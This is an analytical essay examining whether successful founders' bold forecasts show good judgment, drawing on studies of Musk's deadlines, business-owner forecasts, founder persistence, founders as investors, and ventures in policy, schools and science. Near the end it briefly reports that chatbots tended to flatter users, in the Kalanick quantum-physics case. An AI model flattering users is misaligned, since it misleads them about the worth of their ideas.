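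The list has 43 scorable predictions from February 2019 to the end of 2021 (coincidentally the same number as before), and eight came true on time. Ten of the 35 misses are about Tesla's cars driving themselves. Counting those ten as one mistake and the three dates for the battery event as another would raise his success rate from 19% to 25%, still half the rate he says he aims for.

Some of Musk's forecasts were too cautious. He expected Tesla to start making its Model Y by the summer of 2020, and it started in January. He expected deliveries to grow by more than 50% in 2021, and they grew by 87%. But he was much too optimistic about the Cybertruck, a pickup that he said would enter production in late 2021, start at $39,900 and have a version that could travel more than 500 miles on one charge. The first customers got theirs in November 2023. The cheapest version announced then cost $60,990,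 and none could travel much more than 340 miles. The Irish Times' *The Cybertruck flopped, but investors are still buying Musk’s moonshots* (2026) reports that Tesla will wind down Cybertruck production around the middle of 2027.

Musk's companies do often meet their goals eventually. According to The Daily Beast, SpaceX completed 32% of its roughly 150 goals within a year of the target date, and 19% came more than a year late or never. Musk said in 2011 that SpaceX would reach Mars in about ten years, or 15 to 20 at worst, so his worst-case deadline is 2031. Perhaps he is more realistic about whether something will work than about when. That would fit with the 10% chance of success he says he gave Tesla and SpaceX. It would also fit with the planning fallacy, the tendency of people of all kinds to underestimate how long their plans will take.

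Musk's record also seems to have got worse as he became more successful. The Times found that he met nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015, but fewer than half of those from 2020. This would happen if success inflated a founder's confidence. But according to FlowingData, he has been making more promises, while the number he keeps each year has changed little over the past five years. He may have stopped being selective about what he promises, or run out of easy goals. And if he was already aiming to meet 50% of his goals in 2015, he was underconfident then.

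Even a perfect count of Musk's predictions would describe only Musk. People count his predictions because he makes so many and is notorious for missing deadlines, which makes him a very poor stand-in for a typical founder. To learn whether other successful founders also miss their deadlines, someone would need to count predictions by Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and a few dozen less famous founders, using the same rules. The comparison should also include the heads of other car and rocket companies, because their projects run late too.

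### Promises and beliefs

Musk's defenders can say that his deadlines were marketing, or targets to keep his engineers working hard, rather than forecasts. A manager who privately expects a car in two years might announce it for next year because people relax when they have time to spare. Such a manager may be misleading customers, but isn't overconfident.

This is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement that he aims for a 50% chance, unless that statement was also marketing. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and former friend of Musk's, gave the Times the simpler explanation that Musk has become careless about whether what he says is true. If so, many of his deadlines may not reflect any considered belief. An internal schedule that Musk never expected outsiders to see would be better evidence of what he believes than more tweets. Without one, we can conclude firmly from his record how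 much to trust his dates, but we can be less sure whether he believes them.

The small-business studies are much less open to this objection, because the owners gave their forecasts to researchers and had no customers or investors to impress. But they may have been trying to encourage themselves. Bloom and colleagues tested how firmly the owners held their forecasts by randomly varying the reward for accuracy from nothing to $400. At $400, average optimism fell by about three-quarters. A $400 reward is unlikely to change what people sincerely believe about their own sales, so much of the optimism may have been a habit of speaking hopefully, which the owners could drop when they were paid to be accurate.

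The drop may have another cause. An owner who gets paid only for coming within 10% should name the most likely figure, which is lower than the average for a business that has an occasional huge quarter. A larger reward gives owners more reason to work this out, so some may have switched from estimating the average to naming the most likely figure. Their earlier estimates could still have been sincere.

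The payments did little to improve accuracy. Each extra $100 raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the actual result by less than one percentage point, and the improvement was gone by the next survey. Paying founders to take forecasting seriously removed most of their average optimism, but they still couldn't predict their sales accurately. The researchers had expected their experiments to help at least twice as much as they did.

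Yang and colleagues found that most owners didn't remember their past errors, and the typical owner recalled having made none. Owners would probably have had no reason to misremember their errors if their optimism had only been a show for other people. Reminding owners of their real errors every month didn't reduce their overestimation, seemingly because they began blaming outside events. Owners who put more effort into testing ideas about their business did become less optimistic.

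For large companies, this objection most weakens the evidence from the tone of tweets and earnings calls, since a chief executive's job includes promoting the company. Annual reports have a similar problem. The founder-led companies in Hendricks's study were less overoptimistic if they had one of the four biggest accounting firms as auditor, faced a higher risk of lawsuits, or had more analysts following them. That could mean that founders exaggerate less when they are more likely to be caught, or that lawyers and accountants tone down what founders sincerely believe. The objection least weakens the evidence from options, because a founder who keeps them just to look confident is risking real money.

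### When nearly everyone can be above average

Some apparent overconfidence involves no mistake. In their 2011 paper *Apparent Overconfidence*, Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra proved that most people in a group can rate themselves above average even if everyone is reasoning correctly.

For example, suppose 100 founders start out knowing only that half of them are good managers and half are bad. In the first year, ten of the bad managers lose a major customer, and nobody else does. Those ten now know that they are bad. The other 90 consist of 50 good managers and 40 bad ones, so each should estimate a 56% chance of being good. If a researcher asks all 100 whether they are in the better half, 90 will correctly reason that they probably are.

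The proof doesn't show that every high opinion is rational, because a rational group's beliefs have to average out to the truth. In the example, 90 founders put their chance of being good managers at 56% and ten put it at zero. The average is 50%, which is the actual share of good managers. If the 90 had each been 80% sure, their beliefs would have implied 72 good managers among them, when there were only 50. At most 62 of the 100 founders could rationally be at least 80% sure.

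So the owners in the 1988 survey weren't necessarily overconfident when they gave their own businesses better odds than similar ones. A typical owner may have had no bad news yet, and could reasonably expect to do better than average. The size of their odds is still a problem, because they averaged at least 67%, which would be accurate only if at least 67% of the businesses succeeded. The students in the market experiment are also difficult to excuse this way. When rational people enter a market, the profits they expect should match what they earn on average, but the students expected profits and usually made losses.

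Sales forecasts concern a company's future, not its rank. Yang and colleagues conclude that the proof can't explain the overestimation in Utah. It also can't explain Musk's missed deadlines or founders' high earnings forecasts. Perfectly rational forecasters can all overestimate at once if something unexpected happens, such as a pandemic. But the owners Bloom and colleagues studied were too optimistic in all ten waves, and by less during the pandemic than in 2019.

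### Who decides to start

Founders might also expect too much because of who becomes a founder. Suppose 90 people are thinking of opening a café that would earn any of them $50,000 a year. They all estimate honestly, but not perfectly. Thirty of them guess $30,000, thirty guess $50,000, and thirty guess $70,000. If they all have jobs that pay $60,000, only the thirty who guessed $70,000 will quit, and every one of them will earn $20,000 less than expected.

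Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the prize's value. The 90 people were right on average, but a survey of café owners would find that every one of them had been too optimistic, because the people who guessed too low are still at their old jobs. The thirty should have asked why nobody else was opening a café, but they didn't misjudge their own talent.

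This could explain much of the optimism in the 1988 survey, whose owners had just started their businesses. It may also explain some of the excess entry in the market experiment, if students who had overestimated their skill at quizzes were the most likely to enter. It is a poor explanation for founders who have been in business for years. A café owner who expected $70,000 should stop expecting it after a few years of earning $50,000, but the Utah founders with firms at least seven years old were still overestimating.

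Companies choose their projects in a similar way. If Tesla's engineers propose ten new products and Musk picks those that look quickest to build, he will tend to pick ones whose schedules are too short. That might account for the first missed date for a self-driving car. But more than 60 of the goals the Times counted were about self-driving cars and robotaxis, and the early failures were a good reason to set later dates much further out.

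Looking only at founders who succeeded makes founders seem less overconfident. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026) compared applicants' expectations with outcomes for 17 million American business applications. On average, applicants overestimated how many people they would employ in the first year, mainly because many who planned to hire never did. Those who planned to hire and went on to do so usually underestimated the number.

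Suppose ten applicants each expect to have five employees. Seven never hire anyone, and three end up with six. The ten expected 50 employees in total and got 18, but each of the three who hired can truthfully say their business grew faster than planned. Famous founders are extreme cases of those three. Their early forecasts will often look too low in hindsight, even if those forecasts were as overoptimistic as everyone else's at the time.

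## Whether a great success is evidence of good judgment

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study how managers make decisions, showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Their finding weakens one possible defense of the missed deadlines and sales forecasts, that anyone who foresaw something as big and unlikely as Amazon must have good judgment.

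### The careful and the bold

Suppose 1,000 people look at the same 100 projects, one of which will be a hit. Nine hundred of them are careful, and each has a 10% chance of backing the hit and a 1% chance of backing any particular dud. The other 100 are bold, and each has an 80% chance of backing the hit and a 40% chance of backing any particular dud.

On average, 90 careful people and 80 bold people back the hit. The bold make up about 47% of those who back it, though they are only 10% of the whole group. They also back thousands of projects that fail, so only about 2% of their choices succeed, compared with about 9% for the careful.

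The answer changes if the bold people are also better informed, for example if they are just as likely to back the hit but have only a 4% chance of backing any particular dud.

| | Careful | Bold | Bold and better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| People who back the hit | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Duds they back in total | 891 | 3,960 | 396 |
| Share of backed projects that succeed | 9% | 2% | 17% |

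Eighty bold people back the hit whether or not the bold have good judgment, so a list of its backers can't show which is true. Someone also has to count the duds that people backed. In this example, bold people choose better than careful ones if they back fewer than 8% of the duds.

A second hit doesn't prove good judgment. If everyone looks at another 100 projects, one of which is a hit, about nine careful people and 64 bold people will have backed both hits. If the bold people are badly informed, 88% of the people with two hits are poor choosers.

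People who choose projects badly can still get rich. If everyone puts $1,000 into each project they back and a hit pays $100,000, the average careful person makes about $9,000 and the average badly informed bold person makes about $40,000, because the bold are much more likely to have backed the hit. If a hit pays only $30,000, the average bold person loses about $16,000. So backing many long shots can be a sensible way to make money, as Bezos argued with his baseball comparison, but getting rich that way isn't evidence that a person can tell which projects will succeed.

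### Why poor forecasters call extreme events

Denrell and Fang's explanation is that some people overreact to the information they get. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who take everything into account seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare. People who trust a gut feeling predict them much more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens.

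A small model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an outcome $y$ varies around an average of zero, and each forecaster gets a hint $s$, which is the outcome plus some random noise. If both follow a bell curve, the best forecast is

$$\text{best forecast} = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

Here $\sigma_y$ is how much outcomes vary and $\sigma_e$ is how much the noise varies. If both equal 1, a good forecaster halves every hint, because half of the variation in hints is noise, while an overreactor uses the hint without discounting it.

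An outcome counts as extreme if it is above 2, which happens about once in 44 times. The overreactor correctly predicts 64% of these outcomes, and the good forecaster only 6%. But 18% of the overreactor's extreme predictions come true, compared with 61% of the good forecaster's. The overreactor's typical error across all forecasts is also 41% larger, even though both had equally good hints.

Denrell and Fang looked for this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the forecasts of professional economists. In the laboratory, people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors, as Denrell (2013) explains in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. The economists' forecasts came from a Wall Street Journal survey that asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Fang told Freakonomics that across seven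 consecutive surveys, the economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for everyone else.

Sung Won Sohn came closest to the actual results in the last survey Denrell and Fang used. He had predicted high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He reasoned that if people were paying that much, there had to be money around. In the previous two surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

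Two bad rankings and one good one are too few to judge an economist by. The Wall Street Journal later congratulated Sohn and four others on their forecasts from January 2024. He may have become a good forecaster, he may always have been better than the two bad rankings suggested, or he may have had another isolated success. We would need his forecasts from the years in between to tell which.

A critic at Daily Speculations objects that the economists' data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and asks why they didn't use a longer or more recent period. That is a fair complaint about the size of the effect. But Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show a similar effect in a simulation, which doesn't depend on a choice of years. They compared a perfect forecaster, who used all the available information correctly, with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to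 the perfect forecast. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51 and the perfect forecaster's was 0.64. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

Separate evidence comes from *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, in which Broer and Kohlhas find that professional forecasters revise their economic predictions too much, as they would if they were overconfident in their own information. But the finding also fits forecasters who exaggerate on purpose. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters have good reason to keep predicting a crash if people check their forecasts only after one happens. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked only about those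 two predictions.

Denrell extends the argument to founders. He thinks people treat a founder's success like a sprinter's, even though starting a company involves far more luck than running 100 metres. He also says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. That goes too far as a general rule, because backing the hit was a good sign in the example with better-informed bold people. Whether it is a good sign in real founders depends on how they do next time.

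### Founders who succeed again

The careful and bold example is more favourable to successful founders if they are compared with other founders. If each of the 5,021 projects backed by the careful people and the badly informed bold people was a company with its own founder, bold founders started 80% of the companies but only 47% of the hits. A successful founder is then much more likely to be bold than a random member of the public, but less likely to be bold than a founder who failed. So even in this example, where boldness means bad judgment, founders who succeeded should do better on their next attempt than those who failed.

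Real founders do too. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of American companies that raised venture capital between the 1970s and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. After allowing for things such as industry, year and location, they estimated these chances of success:

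| Founder's history | Chance that the current company succeeds |
|---|---|
| Succeeded last time | 30.3% |
| Failed last time | 21.8% |
| First company | 20.9% |

Counting large acquisitions as successes gave similar results. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner 2010), a summary by one of the researchers, gives the same 30% success rate for founders who had succeeded before, but different rates for those who had failed (20%) and for first-time founders (18%).

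Founders with a past success are therefore about nine percentage points more likely to take their next company public. That is a large difference for an investor choosing between two founders, but about seven in ten previously successful founders still didn't do it.

If fixed skill were the whole explanation and everyone tried again, founders who had failed would do worse than first-timers, succeeding about 18% of the time, because the average would stay at 20.9%. Instead, they did slightly better than first-timers. They may have learned something, or investors may have given a second chance only to the most promising of them.

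Past winners could also do better because people treat them differently. A good engineer is more likely to join a founder who has already taken a company public, and a customer is more likely to buy from a start-up that seems able to survive. A founder who was only lucky the first time would then have an advantage the second time.

To separate these explanations, Gompers and colleagues split a founder's first result into timing and everything else. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, but only 18% of those founded in 1985 did. A founder who started one in 1983 therefore had good timing, even if the company failed. If a company started in 1985 succeeded, its founder did better than the timing would predict, through good management, a better idea or luck.

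Timing and everything else about the first result both helped to predict the next one. Founders whose first company had better timing than three-quarters of the others had a 30.5% chance of success with their next company, compared with 23.7% for those with fairly bad timing. The gap for everything else was about the same size.

Timing is the more interesting part, because spotting an industry that is about to take off requires some understanding of the world. Gompers and colleagues argue that timing is a skill, since founders who timed their first company well tended to time the next one well too, and luck alone shouldn't produce that pattern. But the pattern was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for both industry and year. About 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first. Someone who started one internet company in 1995 and another in 1998 would look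 good at timing, but might simply have stayed in the same industry.

The evidence for the effect of reputation is also indirect. Founders who had timed their first company well beat rivals from the same industry and year with their second, but founders who had beaten their rivals the first time didn't time their second company any better. Gompers and colleagues think a reputation for good timing attracted better staff, suppliers and customers. Backing from an experienced venture capital firm raised a first-time founder's chances of success from 14.3% to 20.9%, but made almost no difference to founders who had already succeeded. Either skill or reputation could explain this, because skilled founders need less help and famous ones can attract staff and customers without it.

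Founders' personal wealth seems to matter less. If previously successful founders were funding their new companies themselves at first, they would raise venture capital later than first-time founders, but they raised it earlier.

So skill probably accounts for part of the 30%, but nobody has measured how much. That skill may be in running companies rather than in understanding the world.

### Why the founder can't easily tell

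Founders know things about their success that outsiders don't, such as which decisions were guesses and which plans worked for the reason they expected. That helps them understand the details of what happened, but they can't tell from it how often someone with the same ability would have failed.

Most founders have very few attempts to learn from. In a database of founders connected to Stanford, about 80% had started only one company, according to *Startups and Stanford University* (2017). Only 708 of the 8,753 founders in the venture capital study had started more than one venture-backed company, and on average they started the second more than five years after the first.

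Suppose a founder wanted to know whether their chance of success with each company was 30%, like that of a founder who has succeeded before, or 21%, like a first-time founder's. Each success would favour the higher figure by about 1.4 to one, and each failure would favour the lower figure by about 1.1 to one. If the higher figure were correct, the founder would need to start about 130 companies, on average, before the record favoured it by 20 to one, which would take more than 600 years at five years per company.

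A defender could reply that running a large company for decades involves thousands of decisions, so it is a much longer test of judgment than one attempt. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, which looked at more than 25,000 companies over 45 years, gives this some support. It found that a company needed at least ten years in the top 10% before its performance stood out from chance, and that fewer than 350 companies had performance of any kind that stood out. A founder whose company has stayed on top for 20 years therefore has much better evidence of good judgment than one who sold after three good years. But the years aren't separate tests, because a company that gets lucky one year starts the next with an advantage, as Denrell notes.

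Founders also rarely see the people who were just as able but failed. Imagine 10,000 equally able people who each start a company with a one-in-2,000 chance of a great success. On average five will succeed, and the chance that at least one will is over 99%. Each winner will remember working hard and making some clever decisions, but so will most of the others. A winner who takes credit for this luck may be making an honest mistake.

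Professional investors have far more attempts than founders, but skill is hard to see even in their results. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compares the portfolios of thousands of venture investors with random portfolios, made by replacing each investment with a random one from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to do extremely well, and the best investors did no better than the luckiest of an equal number of random pickers would.

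The measure was crude, since the researchers could see only how much money each start-up raised in its next round, not what investors earned. The random portfolios also contained only companies that some venture capitalist had chosen. So venture capitalists as a group may know a good deal about start-ups, even if the most successful of them don't know more than the rest.

Knowing that a set of examples leaves out failures does little to stop people from drawing conclusions from it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants saw successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their beliefs. Founders may make the same mistake with their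 own success, which is the example they know best.

### What to conclude from one success, two, or a list of forecasts

One success shows that the founder could build that company, in that market, at that time, with the luck they had. It is moderately good evidence that their next company will succeed, but weak evidence that they can predict anything else. Building a giant company may be stronger evidence of skill than an ordinary stock-market listing, but how strong depends on how common skill is. If one founder in 100 were ten times as likely as the others to build a giant company, these founders would build only about 9% of giant companies. If one in ten were that skilled, they would build just over half.

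Two successes are stronger evidence of good judgment than one, provided the failures are counted too. Suppose, generously, that past winners' whole advantage comes from skill, and that founders' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between zero and one. A founder who had succeeded with both of their first two companies would have about a 38% chance with the third. One who had succeeded twice in five attempts would have about a 29% chance with the next, slightly less than someone with one success in one attempt. Two correct bold predictions from someone who has made hundreds could be no evidence of good judgment, or even evidence against it, as in the example where 88% of the people with two hits were poor choosers.

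A list of dated forecasts can show much more about a person's judgment than one great success, because a person can make 50 forecasts in a year but not start 50 companies. Founders who become investors make a number of bets somewhere in between. The forecasts have to be definite enough to check. As *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) explains, "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% chance to a 90% chance, and a forecaster whose prediction hasn't come true can always say that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this by giving almost 300 political experts multiple-choice questions and asking how confident they were. He told Freakonomics that "they think they know more than they do".

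As with claims to special insight, a list of a founder's predictions has to include the ones that failed. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by what the forecaster said, rather than by what happened, avoids favouring people who always predict something enormous. For a founder, that means counting how many of the things they said would be huge became huge.

Even a complete list of someone's forecasts can look good by luck if thousands of people are forecasting, so the best test is a fresh set of questions. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* describes a study in which people predicted the results of an experiment. Non-experts who had done well on the first half of the questions did as well as the experts on the second half. A founder with no training in economics could likewise earn trust on inflation by predicting it well, though that record wouldn't show much about their judgment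 of epidemics.

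## Whether founders' judgment carries over to other fields

Some founders apply their judgment to work closely related to the company that made them rich, for example by starting another company in a new industry. Others apply it to much less related subjects, such as school reform or quantum physics. Researchers can study the closely related moves using data on thousands of companies, but the evidence on the others is mostly anecdotal.

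### Starting a company outside one's field

*When Do Ventures Founded by Research-oriented Entrepreneurs Outperform?* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares founders who stayed in their field with founders who left it, using their published scientific research as a record of what they knew before starting a company. A company counted as inside the founder's field if the founder had published at least one article on a relevant subject, such as medicine for a healthcare company. The researchers matched 2,770 of these founders' companies with companies from the same country, industry and years whose founders had no research background.

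About 8% of the companies had a good result, meaning a stock-market listing or a sale for at least twice the money invested. Companies that scientists founded in their own field were 1.8 percentage points more likely than similar companies to have a good result, while those they founded outside it were 1.6 points less likely. If any listing or sale counts, the scientists who left their field did about as well as everyone else. Founders whose research other scientists cited more often also did better, but only if they stayed in their field.

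It's odd that scientists outside their field did worse than people with no research background, since knowing about proteins shouldn't make anyone worse at selling software. They may have relied on knowledge that didn't apply, or investors may have been so impressed by the scientists' credentials that they funded weaker ideas. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't establish causes. They found that scientists outside their field did better when somebody on the founding team had studied business, economics or law, but having an investor who specialized in the industry made no clear difference.

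Most of these people had never built a successful company, so the study is about whether expertise carries over, rather than whether success does.

### Founders as investors

Investing is a better test of successful founders' judgment, because they can back several companies in the time it takes to build one. *Transferable Skills?* (Gompers and Mukharlyamov, 2022) compared 825 venture capitalists who had founded a venture-backed company with 12,195 who hadn't. It covered American investments from 1990 to mid-2019, and counted one as a success if the company went public or sold for more than the total capital invested in it.

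| Investor's background | Investments that succeeded | Investments that went public | Investments per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded a successful company | 29.8% | 12.4% | 6.7 |
| Never founded a venture-backed company | 23.2% | 9.4% | 5.8 |
| Founded an unsuccessful company | 19.2% | 7.1% | 4.9 |

The unsuccessful founders did worse as investors than people who had never founded a company, which suggests that the experience of founding one is not enough to make someone a better investor.

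Some of the successful founders' lead comes from working at better firms and seeing better start-ups. For instance, 14.1% of their investments went to entrepreneurs who had founded a company before, compared with 8.4% for investors who had never been founders. *Seeing Both Sides* suggests that they might attract good entrepreneurs partly because people building a company may feel a better fit with an investor who has built one too.

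After allowing for the venture firm and several measures of start-up quality, successful founders were still 5.9 points ahead of professional investors in the industry of their own start-up, but only 1.6 points ahead in other industries. Most of the advantage disappeared outside their own industry, even though industries were defined so broadly that all of information technology counted as one.

The remaining lead could come from choosing better companies or from helping them more after investing. Choosing well takes foresight, while helping is closer to what founders did at their own companies. Assigning investors to start-ups at random would be the ideal way to separate the two explanations, and Gompers and Mukharlyamov looked for something close to random assignment.

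They started from the fact that investors tend to fund people like themselves. An entrepreneur who went to the same university as a successful founder is more likely to get that founder's money, whether or not the start-up is any good. So for each start-up's first round of funding, the researchers listed the investors active in the same state, industry and half-year. They then used shared schools, ethnicity and gender to estimate the chance that entrepreneur $i$ would end up with investor $j$:

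$$p_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}/\bar{a}_j}{\sum_k a_{ik}/\bar{a}_k}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is how similar the entrepreneur and the investor are, $\bar{a}_j$ is how similar the investor is to entrepreneurs in that market on average, and the sum covers all the investors. Suppose an entrepreneur's similarity to one investor is twice that investor's average, and her similarity to each of two others equals their average. Her estimated chances of getting money from each are then 50%, 25% and 25%. If only the first investor is a successful founder, she has an estimated 50% chance of getting money from a successful founder.

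Economists call this kind of estimate an instrument. It ignores the quality of entrepreneurs' ideas, so if those with a high estimated chance do better, the most likely reason is the investor's help. By this test, successful founders improved the companies they backed. There was no clear effect for other top investors, although they had looked just as good in the ordinary comparison. Gompers and Mukharlyamov conclude that those investors mostly had better companies to begin with, while the founders added more afterwards.

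This suggests that founders are good at building companies, but it is little evidence of foresight. The finding is also shaky, because the test works only if similarity to an investor affects a start-up's success in no other way, which nobody can check. The estimated effect was about four times the seven-point advantage in the ordinary comparison, which is hard to believe when fewer than a quarter of investments succeed. Some of the help may also have come from the founder's reputation rather than anything the founder did.

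Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, studied the careers of more than 100,000 people at American venture firms. Over their careers, former founders and chief executives of successful start-ups made about 35% more successful investments than the average investor, and those whose start-ups had failed made about 24% fewer. These are totals, so part of the difference may come from making more investments. Jackson and Strebulaev also can't separate the effect of choosing better companies from that of helping them after investing. They report that a 2025 version of Gompers and Mukharlyamov's study found evidence of both, but leaned towards finding and winning better deals. That is nearly the opposite of the 2022 conclusion, so the matter isn't settled.

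Funds with someone from a successful start-up on the team backed more successful companies, but the available data don't show higher returns for their investors after fees. Successful investors may charge enough to keep the extra profit, or the data may be too poor to reveal a difference.

Choosing start-ups is difficult for professionals too. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied one venture firm's ratings of the companies it considered. The firm's ratings of the team helped predict which start-ups would raise at least $1 million, but not which would raise large sums or succeed. Its ratings of the market and the product were more useful. A former founder who backs people because they seem like good founders could easily misjudge which start-ups will succeed in the same way.

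### How a reputation can pass for judgment

Every year Forbes publishes the Midas List, a ranking of 100 top venture investors. Jackson and Strebulaev used it to study how fame affects an investor's results. They predicted each year's list from investors' past investments, then compared those who made it unexpectedly with those who unexpectedly missed it.

Over the next few years, the surprise members were 5.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, more likely than the others to back a company that later succeeded. The list seems to have got them into better deals. If it had made them more helpful investors, or attracted customers and staff to their companies, their older investments should have benefited too, but those did no better than before.

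Comparing investors just above and just below the cut-off gave less clear results. Those just above became 14 percentage points more likely to back a company that later reached $5 billion, but hardly more likely to back a successful company of any kind. Forbes may also have known something about the surprise members that the researchers didn't, since their reconstruction picked out only about 60% of the American venture capitalists on the list.

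Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a famous founder's investments as proof of insight. A founder who has just sold a company for billions will hear from the best entrepreneurs before most other investors do. Some of those entrepreneurs will succeed, and the founder will remember having recognized their promise.

### Government, schools, health and science

Nobody has counted how often founders turn out to be right about subjects further from business, so the best evidence is individual cases. In each of the six below, a successful technology founder made a public claim or commitment on a subject far from their company's business before the result was known. The cases cover public policy, education, medicine and science, and were chosen to include successes. Famous cases are usually extreme, so these can show how founders' judgment goes right or wrong, but not how often.

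At a rally in October 2024, the financier Howard Lutnick asked Musk how much he could cut from the federal budget, which Lutnick put at $6.5 trillion. Musk said he thought he could cut at least $2 trillion. After President Trump put him in charge of DOGE, the cost-cutting programme, his figure fell to $1 trillion by March 2025 and $150 billion by April, according to JLW Newsletter (2026).

DOGE eventually claimed savings of $215 billion, about 11% of Musk's original figure. About $110 billion of that came from contracts, grants and leases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examined those savings in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) and found that some were wrong or lacked evidence. DOGE had listed $1.7 billion from a Defense Department contract that nobody had ended or reduced. It also claimed $113 million from leases, but the 264 leases on its list added up to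 $53.5 million, and 108 of them were already being terminated before DOGE existed.

GAO didn't estimate the true savings, and DOGE officials didn't answer its questions, as Fortune (2026) also reports. A full account may never appear, because the White House told reporters it doesn't plan a final report on DOGE's performance, according to MeriTalk.

Musk could have learned before the rally that the $2 trillion he proposed to cut was more than the government spent in a year on everything Congress funds through annual appropriations, including the military. The Congressional Budget Office put that spending at about $1.8 trillion for 2024. Most of the rest of the budget went on pensions, health care and interest on the debt. Working weekends, which can rescue a late rocket, couldn't enlarge the part of the budget open to cuts. Musk's defenders can say that Congress and the courts got in his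 way and that he left after a few months, but all of that happened after he had set the target.

Mark Zuckerberg had a somewhat better result with schools. In September 2010 he announced on Oprah Winfrey's television show that he would give $100 million to the schools of Newark, New Jersey. He hoped the gift would make the city a national symbol of educational excellence. Other donors roughly matched the money. The journalist Dale Russakoff reports in her book *The Prize* that more than $20 million went to consultants, and that many residents learned of the plan from television. Zuckerberg wanted the district to pay its best teachers much more, as a technology company would, but state law still based layoffs on seniority.

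A 2017 study by researchers at Harvard and elsewhere, funded by Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization, found that Newark students' yearly progress slowed at first. By the fifth year, progress in English was better than before the reforms, but progress in mathematics was not clearly different. The money spent on the reforms may well have helped some children, but Newark didn't become the model for other cities that Zuckerberg had hoped for.

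The foundation of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates spent about $2 billion on American high schools in the 2000s, much of it on creating small schools or dividing up large ones. In 2009 Gates wrote that many of the small schools hadn't significantly raised students' achievement.

Small schools are unusually common among the best schools, as their supporters had pointed out, but also among the worst, as the statistician Howard Wainer showed. This is because a few very strong or very weak students can shift a small school's average. If students differ only by chance, the average of a school with 100 students will vary four times as much as that of a school with 1,600. Someone who looks only at the top of the ranking will think small schools are better even when size makes no difference.

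Later studies in New York, where lotteries decided who got into some small schools, found that these schools raised graduation rates by several percentage points. Gates may have overestimated small schools at first and then given up on them too early. He publicly admitted that the results were disappointing, which makes his record on schools easier to judge than most.

Gates's warning about pandemics was much better. In a 2015 talk, he said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war, and that the world wasn't ready. The World Health Organization later estimated that the Covid pandemic led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

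Gates's warning was right and very important, but epidemiologists had been giving similar warnings for years, and he had spent well over a decade running a foundation that employed many experts on disease. The case is therefore good evidence that a founder can learn a second field, but little evidence that building Microsoft helped him understand viruses.

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, also did well during the pandemic. He thought scientists were waiting far too long for research money, so in April 2020 he helped start Fast Grants, which promised a decision within 48 hours and eventually gave out more than $50 million. One recipient was the Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a cheap saliva test for Covid that American regulators authorized that August. In a survey by the organizers, 64% of recipients who replied said their work wouldn't have happened without the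 grant. The saliva test is stronger evidence than the survey, since recipients may be inclined to praise their funders.

Collison was right that money could move faster, something the founder of a payments company might know. He and his partners had scientists review the applications, so the programme didn't depend on his opinion of virology.

Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber, said on the *All-In* podcast in July 2025 that he had talked with chatbots until he reached the edge of what is known in quantum physics, and had come "pretty damn close" to some interesting breakthroughs. He didn't say what they were, so nobody can check the claim. But he called himself an amateur and expected trained physicists to get much further with the same tools.

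A chatbot may well be able to help with physics, but Kalanick couldn't easily tell a breakthrough from a plausible mistake, especially as chatbots at the time tended to flatter their users. A physicist could have tested the idea against known results. Of the six founders' efforts, the two clear successes both relied heavily on specialists. Specialists don't guarantee success, though, since Gates's foundation had education experts too.

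### When intuition can be trusted

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a good explanation of why judgment that works in one setting fails in another. The two psychologists mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. Gary Klein had spent his career admiring experts' intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his documenting its errors.

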